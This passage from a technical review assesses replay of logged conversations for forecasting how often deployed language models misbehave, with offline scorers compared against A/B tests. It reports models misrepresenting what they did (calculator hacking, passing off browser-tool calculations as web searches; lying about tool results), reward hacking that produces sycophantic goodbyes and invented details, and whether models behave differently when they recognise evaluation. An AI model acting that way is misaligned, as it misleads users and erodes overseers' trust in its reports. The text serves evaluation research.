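A team may care less about the exact rate than about whether a behaviour will become more common. Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's usual "Challenging Prompts", a set of difficult prompts from real traffic that had led earlier models to misbehave. These prompts cover nine of the content categories, which gives 27 cases over the three releases. In 13 of them, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these 13 cases, and the hard prompts did so in 7. Over all 27 cases, replay was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16. For large changes in all categories, including those the hard prompts don't cover, replay was right 84% of the time.

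The gap between 12 and 7 comes from five cases, three about extremism and two about violent wrongdoing. In the extremism cases, no model had failed any of the hard prompts, so they produced a tie, which counted as a miss. Only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4, the release with blind forecasts. Replay got all four right, and the hard prompts got two right. The results favour replay, but there are few cases and most are retrospective.

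The 1.5-times cutoff also depends on the outcome, because nobody knows before release which rates will move that much. A team would see a forecast that differs sharply from the current live rate and have to decide whether to believe it. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's live rate by a factor of at least 1.5. In five of these categories, the rate then moved in the predicted direction. In the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), the rate was forecast to fall but rose.

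The harassment forecast shows one way to reduce such errors. Replay understated harassment for both models. GPT-5.2's simulated rate was 37.6 when its live rate was 56.0, so GPT-5.4's simulated rate of 36.5 indicated hardly any change. The direction scores compare the two models' simulated rates, which cancels any error that affects both equally, as with the judge's offset on the Arena data. A team could forecast the rate itself in the same way, by multiplying the old model's live rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the old model's. For harassment this gives 56.0 × 36.5/37.6 = 54.4, much closer than 36.5 to the actual rate of 63.4. Over the 27 comparable cases, however, the median error falls only from about 1.55 to 1.4, and this calculation was made with the outcomes already known.

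### The two preregistered comparisons

The preregistered tests scored the size of the forecast errors. If a behaviour's live rate is θ and the forecast was p, the loss is

L(p) = −[θ ln p + (1 − θ) ln(1 − p)].

The loss is smallest when p equals θ, and it gives more weight to common behaviours. The forecasts were too low by a factor of 3.5 for extremism and 2.5 for fabricated facts, but the error on fabricated facts added about 40 times as much to the loss because fabricated facts are much more common.

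The researchers compared replay's average loss with that of two simpler forecasts. The first assumed that the rate in each of the 20 categories would be unchanged from the previous model. The second covered the nine categories that have hard prompts. For each of these, the researchers used the three earlier models to fit a line relating the failure rate on the hard prompts to the live rate, on logarithmic scales, and then used the line to predict GPT-5.4's live rate.

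The p-value is the probability that chance alone would favour replay at least this strongly. If neither method were better, each category's difference in loss could equally well have had the opposite sign. Nine categories allow 512 combinations of signs, and 24 of these favour replay at least as much as the observed result, so p = 24/512 = 0.047. The same calculation comparing replay with the previous model's rates gave p = 0.66.

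Replay narrowly passed the test against the hard prompts but failed the test against "same rate as last time", which was a stronger baseline. On non-violent wrongdoing, for example, GPT-5.4 failed none of the hard prompts, so the fitted line predicted a live rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4, much closer to GPT-5.2's rate of 13.3. Summed over the nine categories, replay's loss was lower than the hard prompts' by 54.9 (in units of 10⁻⁵), but lower than the old rates' by only 2.8. The old rates' loss was therefore about 52 lower than the hard prompts', nearly as large an improvement as replay's.

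Replay did worse overall than the old rates in the 11 other categories tested. It gained 97 units on lying about tools but lost 100 on fabricated facts and 57 on calculator hacking.

The p-values also changed as the researchers revised their work.

| Forecasts | p against the previous rates | p against the hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March, at release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April, revised but blind to outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
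| Final, with errors corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The researchers corrected two mistakes after seeing the outcomes. One was in the hard-prompt predictions, and fixing it made that competitor stronger. The other was a typo that made replay look better, with GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts entered as 74 instead of 267.7. Both corrections weakened the case for replay, their own method, so there is no sign that they picked them to get a good result. They still say that the 0.047 should not count as confirmatory, because they already knew the outcomes. The March forecasts, which are the ones OpenAI had at release, passed neither test.

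### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced a new misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues call *calculator hacking*, in which the model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. It was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT traffic across these releases. Their automated audit later found the behaviour in a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment, so they conclude that the audit would have caught it before release. They treat this as limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour that they had discovered by other means.

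Forecasting the behaviour's rate for GPT-5.4 proved much harder than noticing in the audit that it existed. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the forecast implied a fall of about 85%, when the behaviour in fact became about three times as common. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between the replay and live environments, and they accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

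These two results suggest different uses for replay. If the shop finds that one of B's regenerated replies quotes another customer's address, it has found a real fault, whatever the exact rate. A low forecast for a fault that depends on a tool is much weaker evidence that the fault is rare, unless the tool behaves the same way in replay as it does live.

### Forecasts in release documents

OpenAI has published some of these forecasts at launch. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate the harassment policy, which implies 46.6 violations per 100,000 outputs. The live rate was 63.4. The revised April forecast of 36.5 was further off, so making the replay more realistic did not improve every estimate. OpenAI used the published figures mainly to check for regressions, and also as a further sign that very significant increases in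 bad behaviour were unlikely.

OpenAI used prefixes from GPT-5.4 traffic to forecast the behavior of the next release. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives a harassment forecast of about 56 per 100,000 turns and calls the pipeline "still experimental", with estimates that are sometimes significantly biased. It also reports that OpenAI replayed its employees' internal coding work, using a simulator in place of tools outside the codebase. GPT-5.5 appeared slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, though nearly all of the cases were of low severity. Some of the increases came from the model treating existing work as its own or changing code when the user had only asked a question, problems the developers could not have identified from a single overall rate.

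OpenAI was still using the method in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This figure compares two models under replay and does not test a forecast against later use.

### Whether the model can tell

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, which would make the forecast of bad behaviour too low. To see whether replay has this problem, Williams and colleagues gave complete conversations to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with 99–100% for standard evaluations, including tests of coding, mathematics and scheming.

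The copy's reasoning suggests that it relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests seem to have come from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

The researchers also found that the model that wrote the responses mentioned an evaluation in its own reasoning in 0.018% of live conversations, 0.007% of replayed ones and 27% of the scheming evaluations. Reasoning about oversight more generally appeared in 0.12% of live conversations, 0.076% of replayed ones and 62% of the scheming evaluations. In the forum discussion of the announcement by Williams and colleagues, a commenter suggests that the replayed rates are lower than the live ones because replay without simulated tools may produce fewer tool errors and unexpected file changes, which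 tend to make models suspect a test.

There is good evidence that replayed chats don't look like evaluations. There is weaker evidence about whether a model could learn to recognise replay, because nobody asked the model being tested to pick out the replayed conversation from a pair. GPT-5.2 was also continuing conversations from its own deployment, whereas a real candidate continues conversations in which another model wrote the earlier replies, and it might notice the difference in style.

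### Failures too rare to sample

Replay can find a failure only if it occurs in the sample. If a failure occurs in a fraction p of responses, the chance of seeing at least one in n independent prefixes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this probability to 0.95 and solving for n gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or about 3/p when p is small. A 95% chance of observing a failure that affects one response in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 prefixes.

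An audit may need more than one example to detect a pattern. In their calculation, Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would always find a new behaviour that occurred at least ten times. A 95% chance of ten or more cases requires about 15.7/p prefixes, roughly five times as many as a 95% chance of at least one.

| Failure rate | Prefixes for a 95% chance of at least one case | Prefixes for a 95% chance of at least ten |
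|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 16,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 157,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1.6 million |
| 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 | 3.1 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 157 million |

OpenAI puts the practical limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 prefixes would have a 63% chance of containing at least one case. A sample of a million prefixes would have a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in ten million messages.

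The shop's limit is much higher. With 10,000 prefixes, it has at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure only if that failure affects at least 3 replies in 10,000. If B reveals another customer's address once in 20,000 replies, the shop has a 61% chance of seeing no case. Finding no failures in 10,000 replies is still useful, but it shows only that the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. Having B answer each prefix ten times doesn't solve the problem, because a failure that occurs only when a customer mentions a shared account won't appear if no prefix in the sample mentions one.

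The same arithmetic applies to the check after release. Williams and colleagues preregistered a third prediction, that GPT-5.4's live traffic would contain no new kind of misaligned behaviour above a certain rate. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them. With about 700,000 responses, the lowest rate they could rule out was 0.00286%, or one in 35,000. At that rate, they would expect 20 cases. They found no new kind, which supports the prediction if the audit detects every kind of misaligned behaviour that occurs at least ten times.

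Forecasting a change in how often a failure occurs takes more cases than finding the failure. Suppose a behaviour occurs 5 times per 100,000 responses and the candidate would raise the rate by half. With 200,000 prefixes per model, the team would expect 10 cases from the old model and 15 from the new one, a difference that chance could easily produce. For the increase to be about twice its standard error, the team would need about 40 cases from the old model, which would take 800,000 prefixes per model.

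Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky prefixes more often and then correcting for it with the same weights as inverse propensity scoring. If the shop samples chats about shared accounts at 50 times their normal rate, it gives each one a fiftieth of the weight when calculating the overall rate. This works only if the log contains risky chats and the shop can guess which ones they are. If B is the first version that can change a delivery address, last month's customers will rarely have asked for that, and no way of sampling their messages will show how often B changes the wrong address.

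## How replayed conversations differ from live ones

A replay can give the wrong rate either because the prefixes differ from the messages the new model will receive, or because the model runs under different conditions in the replay than in the live product. Once GPT-5.4 was live, Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by having it answer prefixes from its own traffic as well as the GPT-5.2 prefixes used for the forecast.

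### Environment error and prefix error

*Environment error* is the gap between GPT-5.4's replayed rate on its own prefixes and its live rate. The model and the traffic are the same in both, so apart from chance the gap must come from the tools, settings or software around the model. *Prefix error* is the gap between GPT-5.4's replayed rates on GPT-5.2's prefixes and on its own. As ratios, the two multiply to give the full error:

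forecast / live rate = (rate on old prefixes / rate on own prefixes) × (rate on own prefixes / live rate).

The effects of the old prefixes and the replay environment can also partly cancel. If the prefixes raise the rate by half and the environment halves it, the forecast is 0.75 times the live rate.

The replay environment caused most of the error in the worst forecasts. With a perfect replay environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8 to the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect this happened because the replay sampled from the model through different software than the live product uses. They have since fixed this.

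The decomposition covers only GPT-5.4, and the published rates for GPT-5.2 suggest a different pattern. The table lists three of those rates per 100,000 responses. It is based on the assumption that both models answered the older model's prefixes when the researchers compared them in simulation.

| GPT-5.2's behaviour | On GPT-5.1's prefixes | On its own prefixes | Live | Prefix error | Environment error |
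|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 29.2 | 37.6 | 56.0 | 1.3× | 1.5× |
| Sexual content | 37.8 | 100.3 | 88.7 | 2.7× | 1.1× |
| Violent wrongdoing | 6.2 | 26.2 | 25.0 | 4.2× | 1.0× |

The prefixes seem to explain nearly all of a fourfold error for violent wrongdoing, so a better replay environment would not have been enough for every release.

Because prompt A is already live, the shop can measure its environment error before release by replaying A on A's own prefixes and comparing the rates with those in the log. It can't measure B's prefix error until B has traffic, so the best guide is how far the prefixes shifted at earlier releases.

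Recent prefixes may reduce that error. Williams and colleagues sampled prefixes from each model's whole time in use to get broad coverage. They later concluded that the latest weeks might have been better, though changes to system prompts during those months make this uncertain. They also caution that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a large change in the model's capabilities.

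### Older and public logs

Replay was less accurate on *WildChat*, an older public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5-series models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

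Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and found that 95% of the predictions were within 1.04 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 11) of the live rate. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to detect a 50% increase in a failure's rate. Old conversations can still bring out new faults. GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator about as often on WildChat prefixes as in live use, although the models that first answered those users did not have this habit.

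Six of the behaviours, such as lying about tool results, mostly arise when a model uses tools or works through a long task. Sheahan and Carroll report prediction errors about 37 times larger for these six than for the other behaviours. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold across all eight misalignment categories, which include the six, so a few extreme cases probably account for it. It is still plausible that predictions were worse for these behaviours, because about 67% of the sampled conversations had two user messages or fewer, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

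The shop has its own log, so it has little reason to use WildChat. An outside auditor doesn't have that log and usually can't see the model's hidden reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld that reasoning from the grader, the average error on the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, though the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

### When the candidate changes the conversation

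Even a log from yesterday has some prefix error, because a prefix also contains the logging policy's earlier replies. Suppose a customer asks, "Where is my parcel?" In the log, the assistant uses prompt A and answers that standard delivery takes three to five days, and the customer writes back, "It's been eight days." With prompt B, the assistant would have looked up the order and answered that the courier left the parcel with a neighbour on Tuesday. The customer's logged second message doesn't fit that answer, since she would more likely have thanked the assistant or asked which neighbour.

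The shop therefore can't feed B the logged messages one after another. It can avoid the contradiction by regenerating only one response and leaving A's earlier answer in the prefix, but B then has to respond to "It's been eight days" as if it had given the vague answer itself. This tests how well B recovers a conversation that A handled badly, which B may seldom need to do after release. It also misses problems that B's own replies may cause, such as a customer insisting that the neighbour has nothing. If chats average four customer messages, only a quarter of the prefixes are opening messages, which A can't have influenced.

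To go further, the team needs another LLM to play the customer. OpenAI saw no meaningful gain from this, but has published no figures. Li and colleagues found a benefit at Meta, where they tried to predict whether user engagement would rise or fall in an A/B test.

They measured agreement by *F1*. An offline prediction is decisive if its interval excludes zero, and correct if the A/B test then shows a clear effect in the same direction. Precision is the share of decisive predictions that are correct. Recall is the share of clear A/B effects that the offline score predicted correctly. F1 combines the two:

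F1 = 2 × correct predictions / (decisive predictions + clear A/B effects).

With 30 decisive predictions, 20 clear effects and 15 correct predictions, F1 is 60%. The studies of simulated turns use a slightly different scoring convention from Meta's main audit, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

Li and colleagues used 130 contrasts from six A/B tests. Each version of the assistant answered the same 1,000 prefixes, and a simulated user continued the conversation. The researchers averaged the engagement classifier's scores over the replies so far.

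| Simulated user turns | F1 | Correlation with the A/B effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.2% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 79.4% | 0.86 |
| 2 | 79.2% | 0.87 |
| 3 | 81.9% | 0.88 |
| 4 | 81.2% | 0.87 |
| 8 | 76.2% | 0.81 |

Most of the gain came with the first simulated turn. The gain is probably smaller than it looks, because the starting F1 of 68.2% with 1,000 prefixes seems to be low by chance. Without any simulated turns, 500 prefixes gave 74.7% and 2,000 gave 79.0%. At the best depth for each set, simulated turns added 8.0 points with 500 prefixes, 13.7 with 1,000, 1.8 with 2,000 and 2.6 with 5,000.

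Li and colleagues also chose the best depth on the same contrasts they used to measure the gain. On a broader set of 218 contrasts from 11 experiments, three simulated turns added 6.6 points, with a range from −6.7 to 23.7, so the benefit remains unproven. Longer conversations also did not correct for a bad scorer. In five later experiments where the raw classifier score often pointed in the wrong direction, none of the 25 decisive predictions based on it from simulated conversations was correct.

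The results from OpenAI and Meta don't necessarily conflict. A grader can see an invented delivery date in a single reply, but whether the customer comes back may depend on how the next few exchanges go. The shop therefore has more reason to simulate a customer when predicting return visits than when counting invented dates.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

Agreement with the A/B tests had fallen by the eighth simulated turn, perhaps partly because some long conversations exceeded the classifier's length limit and dropped out. But when Li and colleagues scored only the last reply, F1 fell from 83.5% at three turns to 57.5% at eight, which suggests that the late replies were themselves misleading.

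One likely cause is that simulated users are too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 LLM simulators playing customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, with the same support agent. The simulators tended to give all their details at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, whereas people pushed back. The simulators also overrated the agent. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale.

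On an index of resemblance to people, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other. The index averages six components. Communication style accounts for about 7 points of the 16.7-point gap, and task success for only 0.6. Averaged over tasks of different difficulty, the simulator's success rates differed from the human ones by about 12 percentage points, compared with 8 points between groups of people. A simulated customer can therefore write quite unlike a person and still give roughly the right success rate. However, a 12-point error could easily hide the difference between two prompts, unless it affects both equally. Zhou and colleagues' participants were also acting out instructions, so real customers with missing parcels may differ further from the simulator.

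More detailed instructions seem to help simulators imitate people. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people worked with one of nine assistants on a mathematics problem or a document. They then gave a simulator a profile of each person's knowledge, preferences and writing habits. The rank correlation between simulated and human ratings of the assistants rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents.

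An LLM extracted those profiles from the people's own conversations, so the shop could do the same with its log. But a customer in the log may have become impatient because A was unhelpful, and a simulator with that customer's profile would act impatient with B from the start.

### Choosing where to cut the conversation

Each simulated turn takes compute, so a team that simulates several turns per prefix may prefer to start with the prefixes where the candidates are most likely to differ. Li and colleagues had an LLM judge read each complete logged conversation and rate every user message on a five-point scale. The judge rated a message high if the next reply could change the user's progress and if a weaker and a stronger assistant would probably answer it differently. "It's been eight days" might get a 5, and "thanks" a 1.

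For messages rated 3 or more, the judge also recorded features such as how much a good answer depended on the earlier conversation and whether the turn was "make-or-break". The researchers multiplied these ratings to score each message and cut each conversation at its highest-scoring message. They then ranked whole conversations by their five highest-scoring messages.

With 100 conversations, this selection gave an F1 33.9 points higher than random samples from the same pool. The advantage fell to 15.3 points with 500 conversations and 2.9 with 1,000. There could be no advantage at 5,000, which was the entire pool. The choice of turn may matter less. Across 243 contrasts, a set of conversations cut at critical turns reached 66.2%, compared with 65.3% for a set cut at the last user message. The two sets contained different conversations, so this small difference may not come from where they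 were cut.

Critical turns help rank candidates but are a poor basis for forecasting rates, because they overrepresent difficult moments. Meta's selection also left out conversations with only one user message. If the shop's assistant invents a date in 3% of replies at critical turns, the rate over all replies could be far lower. The judge's input also included how each conversation had continued under the old assistant, so it may have selected moments that mattered mainly because of what that assistant did next.

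### Tools and outside state

Tool calls can make even a single reply hard to replay. If B can issue refunds, a live call during replay could pay a real customer twice. If the shop blocks the call, B doesn't get the result it would have used in its answer. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, many of which depend on the results of earlier ones.

Williams and colleagues had a second LLM write the result that each tool would have returned. They gave this simulator four aids:

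- The original run, so that it could return the recorded result for an identical call and reproduce failures such as a lost connection.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could safely run commands.
- A searchable collection of calls and results from other conversations.
- Read-only access to network services.

In a test on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 redid the last part of each task with the simulated tools. Another LLM, the discriminator, then compared the real and simulated versions side by side and had to pick the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

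The result is encouraging, but the two versions came from different models, so a perfect discriminator could have used differences in their behaviour, as well as flaws in the tools, to tell them apart. The actual discriminator still did no better than chance, which may partly reflect its own limits. A more direct check is to replay GPT-5.4 on its own coding traffic. OpenAI reports that the rates of misbehaviour in this replay were "just about" within the error bars of the real ones.

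The shop could build the first three aids from its log and a dated copy of the order database. The database copy matters most because the original run has no result to reuse when B looks up an order that A never checked. Read-only access to the live database would prevent accidental refunds, but it shows today's order status instead of the status at the time of the conversation. A simulator might also invent a realistic but wrong status for this customer. In either case, the shop could still count how often B contradicts its tools, but not how often B tells customers the truth.

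### Learned models of the environment

A team can train a model on logged tasks to predict what the environment will return, instead of prompting an LLM to imitate the tools. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that act over many steps, such as those that shop on a website.

The method compresses each logged observation, such as a web page, into a list of numbers. A *diffusion model*, which turns random noise into a prediction by removing the noise in stages, learns to produce the next observation from the history and the agent's latest action. The candidate acts on that prediction, the model predicts the next observation, and this repeats until the task ends. Another component predicts the reward at each step, and the candidate's estimated value is its average total reward over many runs. Because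 the model produces each observation as a whole instead of word by word, one wrong word can't spoil the rest of the observation, but an error at one step can still affect all the later ones.

Liu and colleagues tested six combinations of agents and tasks. The rank correlation between estimated and real performance averaged 0.82, compared with 0.48 for the next best method, self-normalized reweighting. They attribute some of that method's successes to rounding errors. Reweighting was bound to perform poorly here because the probability ratios for whole tasks spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

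But the ranking was easy. In five of the six tests, the candidates were versions of one agent that took random actions 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. The shop's two prompts would differ much less than an agent that shops sensibly and one that clicks at random. With only five versions to rank, the uncertainty is also large, and one correlation of 0.67 had an interval from −0.91 to 1.00.

The method also steers each predicted observation to suit the candidate's likely next actions, but in reality the page that follows a given click doesn't depend on which agent will read it. The steering arises because the derivation leaves out the logging policy's unknown probabilities. Including them would make the extra term average exactly 1 and drop out. Removing the steering cut one rank correlation from 0.90 to 0.30 in a single run, so it may help with ranking, but it makes the estimated values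 hard to interpret as forecasts. The steering also requires access to the candidate's internal calculations, which commercial services rarely provide.

### Missing personal context

Chat products may add saved memories or the user's past activity to the prompt. Even a complete record of the conversation can omit this information, and a replay without it gives the model a different context from the live conversation.

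Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts. They compared the answers with those the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave when called repeatedly without user history. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of the answers without history but in 35% of those from users' accounts. For Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%.

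Personalization may not explain the whole gap, because a chat product also has its own system prompt and settings. To imitate personalization, Wang and colleagues added random past conversations from WildChat, past conversations related to the question, or a short description of an invented user. The descriptions produced the most varied answers, usually more varied than those from real accounts. These answers may still be inaccurate, because an invented user may receive recommendations that real users would not. The study used few prompts, and the researchers chose its four benchmark questions because the answers already varied.

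The shop can avoid most of this problem by logging the context exactly as the model received it, including any saved notes about the customer. But those notes may still come from conversations with A. If A recorded "prefers short answers" and B would have recorded the customer's usual delivery address, a replay will not show how B performs with its own notes.

### Running the candidate silently

Some of these gaps disappear if the candidate runs at the same time as the live system. Schultzberg and Ottens call this *counterfactual logging*. One model serves the user while the system records what other models would have returned for the same request. When a customer writes to the shop, the system sends A's reply and only logs B's. B receives the current order status, the customer's saved notes and this week's questions, so the team doesn't need to reconstruct them later.

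The drawback is that B must already run inside the live system, whereas a replay can test a prompt that someone wrote that morning. The shop also pays for two replies to every message, and it must still block or simulate any action that changes something, such as a refund. After the first message, B is continuing a conversation that A shaped, as in a replay. Because the customer reads only A's reply, the shop still has to predict how she would have reacted to B's.

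## Offline scores compared with completed A/B tests

A company that has already run A/B tests can use them to check an offline scorer. It has each candidate from those tests answer a fixed set of prompts, scores the replies, and compares the scores with what users did when the candidate was live. This requires no new experiments, but the researchers already know the results when they choose what to compare, and the next candidate may not resemble the old ones.

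### Ten versions of Meta's assistant

Han and colleagues made this comparison with the Love-reaction classifier described earlier. It estimates the chance that a user will give a reply a heart, based on the reply and up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. Users give hearts to about 0.1% of messages. Meta chose this signal partly because it correlated with later use. Users whose share of hearts on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For the same difference in thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher.

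The researchers then had ten past versions of the assistant answer the same 10,000 prompts. Meta had not trained any of these versions directly to get Love reactions. Across the ten versions, average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions measured in each version's A/B test.

Ten points leave some room for luck. The usual way to calculate an interval is to convert the correlation r to

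z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). Here z is 1.83 and its standard error is 0.38, so the 95% interval for z runs from 1.09 to 2.57. Converted back, that is a correlation between 0.80 and 0.99.

Even 0.80 would be a strong relationship, but the calculation treats the versions as ten independent draws from one population. Successive versions of an assistant share much of their training, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Meta also removed the numbers from the published graph, so it is hard to judge how large the differences were.

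Across ten versions, a higher score went with more Love reactions for the kinds of change Meta was making at the time. This does not establish Han and colleagues' broader conclusion that the score could stop the release of any model that would reduce Love reactions. They warn that long-term outcomes such as retention are much harder to predict, and advise using the score only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

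### Training for Love reactions

Meta next used the Love score as a training target. It trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in how much weight the Love score had alongside helpfulness and safety. In training, the model wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the one with the best score. A penalty kept it from moving too far from the original model. Each version then answered at least a million live prompts.

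| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the Love score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average Love score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in Love score | | +18% | +33% |
| Change in live Love reactions | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

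Oversampling in training makes the raw scores far higher than the live rate, so only relative changes can be compared. The scores rank the three versions correctly. The sizes of the changes are also compatible with the live results, whose 95% intervals run from 0.7% to 18.7% for the moderate version and from 18.7% to 37.4% for the aggressive one. Those intervals are somewhat too narrow because they treat every prompt as independent, although one user may send many.

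The score therefore still predicted Love reactions after it was used for training, but Love reactions became a worse guide to the quality of the answer. Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero. The difference of 0.25 between the baseline and the aggressive version is easier to interpret. It means that an annotator would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time, if the helpfulness model is accurate.

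The aggressive version also picked up closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. The model therefore learned to end conversations, and it said goodbye several times in a row to a user who was typing gibberish. Both optimised versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

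The extra goodbyes probably explain little of the 28% increase in Love reactions. Even if each one doubled the chance of a Love reaction, adding them to another 2.1% of replies would raise the rate by only about 2%. Replies also became more cheerful, and Love reactions grew most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, so the change in tone is a more likely cause. If the shop trained its assistant this way, the assistant might get more Love reactions but help fewer customers find out where their parcels were.

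For the GPT-4o update that flattered users, the offline evaluations generally agreed with the favourable A/B tests because neither measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results. According to OpenAI, the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which probably helped weaken the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

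### Why optimisation can spoil a good score

A correlation measured on ordinary replies mostly reflects the common kinds of reply. Optimisation selects whatever scores highest, including kinds of reply too rare to have affected the correlation.

A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has three possible outputs. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their scores work out to 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. For the shop, the outputs could be an answer based on the order record, a vague answer and a cheerful goodbye. Suppose prompt A produces each of the first two 49.5% of the time and the goodbye 1% of the time. The correlation between score and quality across A's replies is 0.94.

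Now suppose the system writes n replies to each message and sends the one with the highest score.

| Replies to choose from | Share of goodbyes sent | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.551 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.612 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.623 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.633 | 0.58 |

Choosing among four replies helps because it mostly replaces vague answers with good ones. A set of 100 replies usually includes a goodbye, which always scores slightly higher than the rest. The average score keeps rising as the number of replies grows, so a team that watched only the score would not notice the problem.

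This pattern is called *overoptimisation*. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) credits Gao and colleagues with showing that the gap between score and true reward grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger. But a flawed score does not always lead to a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every reply, which leaves the choice of reply unchanged. The decline comes from errors that are larger for the replies that optimisation favours.

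Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a limit on how bad the damage can be. If gains are measured in standard deviations across the original policy's replies, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [score gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

Here r is the correlation between score and quality under the old policy, and χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. χ² grows quickly when the new policy often writes replies that the old one hardly ever wrote. In the shop's example with four replies, χ² is 0.8 and the formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.60 standard deviations; the actual gain is 0.76. With 100 replies, χ² is about 39 and the formula allows a loss of up to 1.10; the actual loss is 1.07. A correlation of 0.94 therefore rules out a loss only while the new policy stays close to the old one.

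In an experiment with language models, Laidlaw and colleagues used a small reward model as the score and a larger one in place of true quality. Training on the small model's score without a penalty lowered the larger model's score from 16.37 to 9.16. Training with a penalty based on χ² raised it slightly, from 16.37 to 16.94. The researchers found that a policy could also exploit the larger model with enough training, so it was an imperfect standard.

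The faults that appear depend on what the scorer rewards. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained models against two scorers, neither of which checked facts. One rewarded confident, specific answers, and models trained on it invented details about nonexistent things in 97–100% of test questions. The other rewarded signs of diligence, and models trained on it deflected 67–98% of factual questions. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in score did not appear under the more trusted "gold" reward models.

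The shop could have this problem without training anything. Trying 100 wordings of prompt B and keeping the one with the highest average score also optimises against the judge. The effect should be weaker than when choosing among 100 replies to every message, but the winning prompt's score will still tend to be too high.

### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

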